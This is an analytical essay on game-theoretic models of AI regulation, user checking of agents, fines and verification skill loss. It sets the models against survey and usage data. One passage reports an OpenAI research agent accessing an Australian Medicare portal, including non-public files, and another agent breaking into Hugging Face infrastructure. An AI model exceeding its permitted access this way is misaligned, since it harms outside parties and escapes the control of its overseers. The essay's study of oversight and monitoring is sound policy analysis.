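Enforcement can be permanent if the regulator loses when it does nothing. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a government, companies whose AI generates either true or false information, and users who adopt that information or ignore it. The government gains directly from regulating, loses public trust if it doesn't, and gains more when users adopt true information under regulation. In one example, these three amounts are 6, 5 and 4, and regulating costs 10. The government is then better off regulating than not, by 1 when all information is false and by 5 when all of it is true and adopted.

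In the baseline model of Alalawi and colleagues, this gain is never positive, and with rewards for catches it shrinks as developers improve. Here it grows as companies improve, so no cycle starts. A market with regulation, true information and adoption is stable if each of the three parties has a net gain from its choice. This shows what a committed regulator could achieve, but the commitment is built into the payoffs, while the other models are meant to explain it.

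Even a committed regulator needs strong enough sanctions. In another set of runs, producing true information cost a company 10. When the reward for true information and the penalty for false information totaled 2 or 4, all 64 starting points ended with companies producing false information, users rejecting it, and the government regulating to no effect. When they totaled 11 or 22, all 64 ended with companies producing true information and users adopting it. Alalawi and colleagues similarly require the fine to exceed the cost of compliance.

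Li and colleagues conclude that market incentives alone cannot curb misinformation, but their own conditions allow an exception. If regulating costs the government more than it gains, a market in which companies produce true information and users adopt it can be stable without regulation, provided that sales and the fear of a damaged reputation outweigh the cost of accuracy. This state corresponds to the unenforced safe state that the 2024 preprint wrongly calls stable. It can be stable here because companies earn nothing from false information, whereas in the preprint's model a careless developer makes the same sales as a careful one. The assumption that false information earns nothing is optimistic, since much false content does attract paying audiences.

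### When the audit measures the wrong thing

A regulator can enforce its standard perfectly and still fail users if the standard is wrong. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) takes the audit as given and studies competition between two kinds of AI agent, presented as genies in a village. One does whatever makes the person asking feel satisfied. The other scores each possible action for harm before it acts, and may refuse a wish or propose a different one. Villagers talk about how their wishes turned out and gradually remember which genie caused harm.

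The audited agent is less pleasant to use, but it can still displace its rival under certain assumptions about how readily villagers respond to shared experience. As in the market without checking, there is a critical level of adoption above which the audited agent almost always takes over and below which the community tends to return to the approval-seeking agent. The community must also have few enough independent sources of experience for the takeover to happen before its shared resources run out.

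The audit guarantees only that, by its own scoring, the chosen action is no worse than refusing or doing exactly what the user asked. Suppose an audit of customs agents gives data leaks a weight of 1 and wrong tariff codes a weight of 0.1, while customers give both a weight of 1. A change that prevents one leak and causes three wrong codes improves the audit score by 0.7 but leaves customers worse off by 2. The guarantee extends to the community only if the audit's weights are close to the community's and the agent mostly reduces harms that both weight similarly.

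In Alalawi and colleagues' model, users who lose money on a system imitate those who stayed away, so a bad regime eventually loses its users. Lewis-Sandy finds instead that once the audited agent is dominant, the community stays with it, even if the audit doesn't reflect the community's values or the harm appears only after everyone has switched.

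## How real users check and what cutting corners costs developers

The models use assumed values for how often users check, how burdensome each check is and how much a careless developer loses. Field data from 2025 and 2026 can replace some of these. The best data on checking comes from programmers, because the AI agents they work with record every approval.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user switched the requests off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic reports from its own usage data that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The change takes hundreds of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere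 else*. This resembles the models' users, who trust after a good record, but the threshold is far higher than the models' three rounds.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, so a count of approvals exaggerates the drop in monitoring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, also notes that some users may simply have disliked the default setting, which required approval, and changed it. Users whose early sessions went badly may also have quit, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users.

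Users can approve a request without reading it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for harmless commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

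The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. An automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, now replaces most of these requests by default.

People did better in a smaller experiment with 94 participants, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in the human-approval condition allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Those who had written their own permission rules allowed 67%, but their rules had already determined which actions they saw, so the gap doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

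In the game between users and developers, every check reveals whether the developer complied. If a check worked only 13.6% of the time, a developer that cut corners from the start would pass a truster's first three checks about 65% of the time. An exploiter would start cutting corners only after gaining her trust. From then on she would check a quarter of rounds and catch it in only 3.4% of rounds, just below the 3.6% needed to deter exploiters. The comparison is rough because a round of customs work is not the same as one command, but the models' checks are clearly more reliable than is realistic.

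### What office workers say they do

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025). They found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

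American workers describe themselves as more careful. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*, 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% said they usually trust it as it is. The survey covered just over 1,000 employed adults, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that, among more than 400 engineering professionals and students, nearly nine in ten said they verify outputs before relying on them.

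The surveys ask different questions, and a worker who checks most AI output could truthfully say she sometimes relies on it unchecked. An engineer may also have more to lose from a mistake than an office worker drafting an email. People probably overstate how much they check, too. Still, even 40% is far more than the 11% of users who must check to make compliance profitable in the model when the fine is low. If real checks worked like the model's, hardly any developer would profit from cutting corners.

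### What a check costs

Suppose the customs agent saves the freight company an hour per use, and that this hour corresponds to the benefit of 4. A checking cost of 0.1 is then a minute and a half. Checking every round stops being worthwhile for any user once a check takes nine minutes, and even distrust after a bad record stops being worthwhile at 16 minutes.

Whether real checks fit within these limits depends on the task. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output, though the tools they used are now out of date. HR Dive reports a 2026 survey in which 28% of US adults said workplace AI needs attention almost every time and 54% said it sometimes does.

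When a user skips a check, someone else may have to do the work. In a survey of 2,078 employed Americans, nearly half of all respondents and 59% of daily AI users had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI, according to Q92.3's *Nearly half of U.S. workers have had to fix a coworker's AI-generated*. The model subtracts ε from the payoff of the user who checks, so it leaves out this extra work for coworkers.

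Han and colleagues argued in 2020 that checking an intelligent agent would take more effort than checking a person, because the agent is less transparent. Permission requests illustrate the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, some to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

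Better presentation could make checking easier. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that tools should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has accessed.

All of these checks examine an agent's work but don't show whether its developer ran the safety tests. Customers often can't find that out however much they spend, because most agents' developers publish no internal safety results.

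### Whether users leave

In the model, a user who checks leaves after one bad round, but real users often correct the mistake and carry on. In the survey reported by HR Dive, only 37% said AI is right most of the time without fixes. In the Melbourne study, over two-thirds of respondents used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

Developers face considerably less pressure to comply when checkers stay after noticing a bad round. If checkers notice every bad round but only one in ten of them leaves each time, a careless developer keeps a checker for an average of 6.5 rounds out of ten, instead of the one round it would get if they all left the first time. With a fine of 0.1, and if all other users always adopt, the share of users who must check to make compliance profitable rises from 11% to 29%.

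Publicised failures might do more damage, but the evidence is poor. Google's AI search summaries remained in use after they suggested putting glue on pizza, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that they had more than two billion monthly users. Those users didn't necessarily choose the feature, because the summaries appear above ordinary search results. Overall growth can also hide the loss of some users. A proper test would compare a developer's cancellations after a failure with cancellations at a similar competitor that had no failure.

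### The fines on the books

The main laws on the most capable models set these maximum penalties:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
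| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

We can compare these with v by treating the developer's benefit of 4 as its revenue from a customer. For a company that sells only AI, 3% of turnover is 0.12, which is close to the lowest fine that Bashir and colleagues simulate and well below the assumed compliance cost of 0.5, even if the Commission imposed the maximum every year. For a company that earns a tenth of its turnover from AI, 3% of turnover is 30% of its AI revenue, or 1.2. The maximum fine exceeds 0.5 only if AI brings in less than 24% of turnover. The European rule could therefore deter a diversified technology company but not a specialised AI laboratory.

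The state fines are tiny compared with the model's cost of compliance, which is an eighth of revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would have to commit 1,250 violations a year, at $1 million each, for its fines to reach that amount.

But that comparison is somewhat unfair to the states. California mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and writing a framework costs much less than an eighth of revenue. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a developer publish its framework, but is less likely to make it delay a profitable release because the framework requires more tests.

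The Commission can also call on a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Losing the European market could cost far more than the fine, much as losing a customer does in the evolutionary game.

### A handful of developers

The simulations use 100 developers, while only a few companies train the most capable models. This difference matters because cutting corners can spread more easily among fewer developers. In the market without checking, with a fine of 1 and all users adopting, a developer that cuts corners earns 0.5 less than its competitors. If developers copy one another with some randomness, the chance that the rest will all end up cutting corners too is 1 in 2,900 among 100 developers and 18% among five.

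The same formulas then give a very different picture of the long run:

| Long-run state | 100 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems in use | 60% of the time | 46% |
| Unsafe systems in use | Almost never | 28% |
| Unsafe systems that nobody uses | 40% | 20% |
| Safe systems that nobody uses | Almost never | 6% |

Because there are so few developers, a practice with lower payoffs can spread through the whole industry by chance before users react. Firms that compare payoffs more precisely would adopt such practices less often, and large laboratories have accountants and lawyers to help them make the comparison.

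Bashir and colleagues partly answer the objection with simulations in which developers learn without copying anyone. When agents gave each new payoff four times as much weight as in the base case, all developers cut corners once a check cost 1.5, while some still complied at that cost in the base case. These simulations also have 100 developers, and none of them anticipates how users will respond, as a company with a third of the market surely would.

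In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues concede that most models of AI development focus on races in which the winner takes nearly everything. They propose studying markets where several kinds of developer coexist, including companies that share safety tests.

### When employers choose

Many people who use AI at work did not choose to. According to SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals report pressure to use AI in their roles. Employers can also decide how much checking takes place. Anthropic says one customer, Garner Health, made the automated check in Claude Code the default for all 550 employees.

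Treating the employer as the user works for adoption, because the employer signs the contract and can cancel it. It works less well for checking, because the clerk does the work while the employer gets most of the benefit. Suppose that checking lowers the clerk's payoff by the full 0.1, that she bears only a quarter of the harm, and that the company drops a bad agent when she reports it. Average compliance in the cycle between checking users and developers then falls from 86% to 44%. If she bears less than about a seventh of the harm, she has no reason to check.

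An employer can correct this by requiring the checks or paying for the time they take, and a large company can hire a specialist whose work covers thousands of uses. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that real users differ in their capacity to monitor. A version of the game with separate employers and employees would need two sets of payoffs for each user.

### Harm to people outside the market

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

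Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August. It was reviewing old training and evaluation runs because another of its agents had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the affected agency. Staff read the email the next day, told the national cyber security authorities on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

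Services Australia had not adopted the agent, so it could neither check it nor punish OpenAI by leaving. OpenAI's customers could leave, but they lost nothing from the breach. In the model's terms, μ can be positive for the user even when an unsafe system harms somebody else. Unsafe systems then stay in wide use unless the fine exceeds the cost of compliance, as in the game without checking.

So the model by Bashir and colleagues can already predict behaviour when outsiders suffer. But it leaves out the outsiders' losses, so by its measure such a market would be a modest success for its users. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes those losses central. In its theory, companies profit from deploying AI that nobody has verified while the public bears much of the risk.

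The breach also came from a research model, whereas developers in the game are fined only for systems that users have adopted. Changing the value of μ cannot fix this omission. A rule that applied only after sale would miss accidents during development. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how existing criminal and privacy law might apply to such incidents.

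A duty to report incidents quickly would help only if it defined them broadly enough. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines the term largely by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion into a statistics portal might not qualify.

### Failures that seldom show

In the model, an unsafe system does visible harm every time it is used. If skipped tests instead caused one bad customs form in 1,000, and the freight company checked a quarter of its forms, it would catch a bad one after 4,000 forms on average. That would take 40 days at 100 forms a day, or 77 years at one a week. If the reviewer overlooked as much as Anthropic's testers did, the average would rise to about 29,000 forms.

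Even slow detection can deter a developer from cutting corners when the customer relationship is long. With the default payoffs, a fine of 0.1 and a reviewer who catches every bad form she checks, complying is more profitable if the customer would otherwise stay for at least 880 uses. If she catches bad forms at the testers' rate, the threshold rises to about 6,500 uses. Both figures assume that the customer leaves at the first failure and that the developer values distant sales as much as immediate ones.

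Rare failures also change μ. If 999 uses out of 1,000 bring the full benefit, μ is negative only when the harm from the one failure is more than 999 times the benefit of a good use. The harm must be about 1,200 times that benefit for μ to reach its default of −0.2. Below 999 times, μ is positive and users have no reason to leave. Even if μ is negative, users who copy successful neighbours may see years of good results before a failure.

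Bashir and colleagues say their model leaves out, among other things, the partial visibility of incidents. They cite media investigation as one form of monitoring, and pooling experience shortens the time it takes to catch a failure. If 1,000 companies each file one form a week and share what they find, they will catch a failure in about four weeks.

Automated checks could shorten it further. One that examined every form and recognised 89% of the bad ones would need about 1,100 uses on average. Anthropic's check may do much worse on customs forms, since it looks for destructive or unauthorised actions and may be unable to recognise a wrong tariff code. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. A customer who relies on a developer's own automated check must also trust the developer to have built it properly.

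### Losing the ability to check

Users who stop checking an AI's output may forget how to check it. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) treats this loss of skill as a collective problem. Users choose among five policies, from working through the AI's reasoning themselves to accepting its output by default. They switch policies depending on how competent the system seems, how noticeable its errors are and how much effort checking takes.

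Careful users can then lose out to faster colleagues who delegate everything. Hila calls the result *delegation lock-in*. The benefit of delegating is the quality of the results divided by the effort, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Suppose effort is 1 and the bonus is half the share of people delegating. If that share rises from 10% to 90% while quality falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the benefit still rises from 0.95 to 1.15, so each person has a good reason to join in even as the work gets worse.

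Hila also describes an outcome in which a minority of users keep checking, much like the mix of checkers and free riders in the inspection game. Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether colleagues discuss standards openly and whether institutions enforce them.

Catalini and colleagues describe another, slower process. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so a company that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future reviewers. Experts may also make themselves replaceable by turning what they know into training data. Verification then becomes scarcer as AI output grows.

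Both papers argue that skills will erode, but neither measures this. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it probably reflects fatigue or habit. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the decline. It also measured how well doctors found growths unaided, which is related to catching an AI system's mistakes but is a different skill.

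The published evolutionary models cannot show such a decline because they keep ε, the cost of a check, fixed. If users became less skilled at noticing carelessness and this raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, developers' average compliance in the inspection game would fall from 93% to 49%, even if users adopted the best available checking strategy at each cost.

Companies can test whether this is happening to their reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals that the system will block before they do damage. If the freight company planted a wrong tariff code in a few forms each month, it would learn within a year whether its clerks were still reading the forms.
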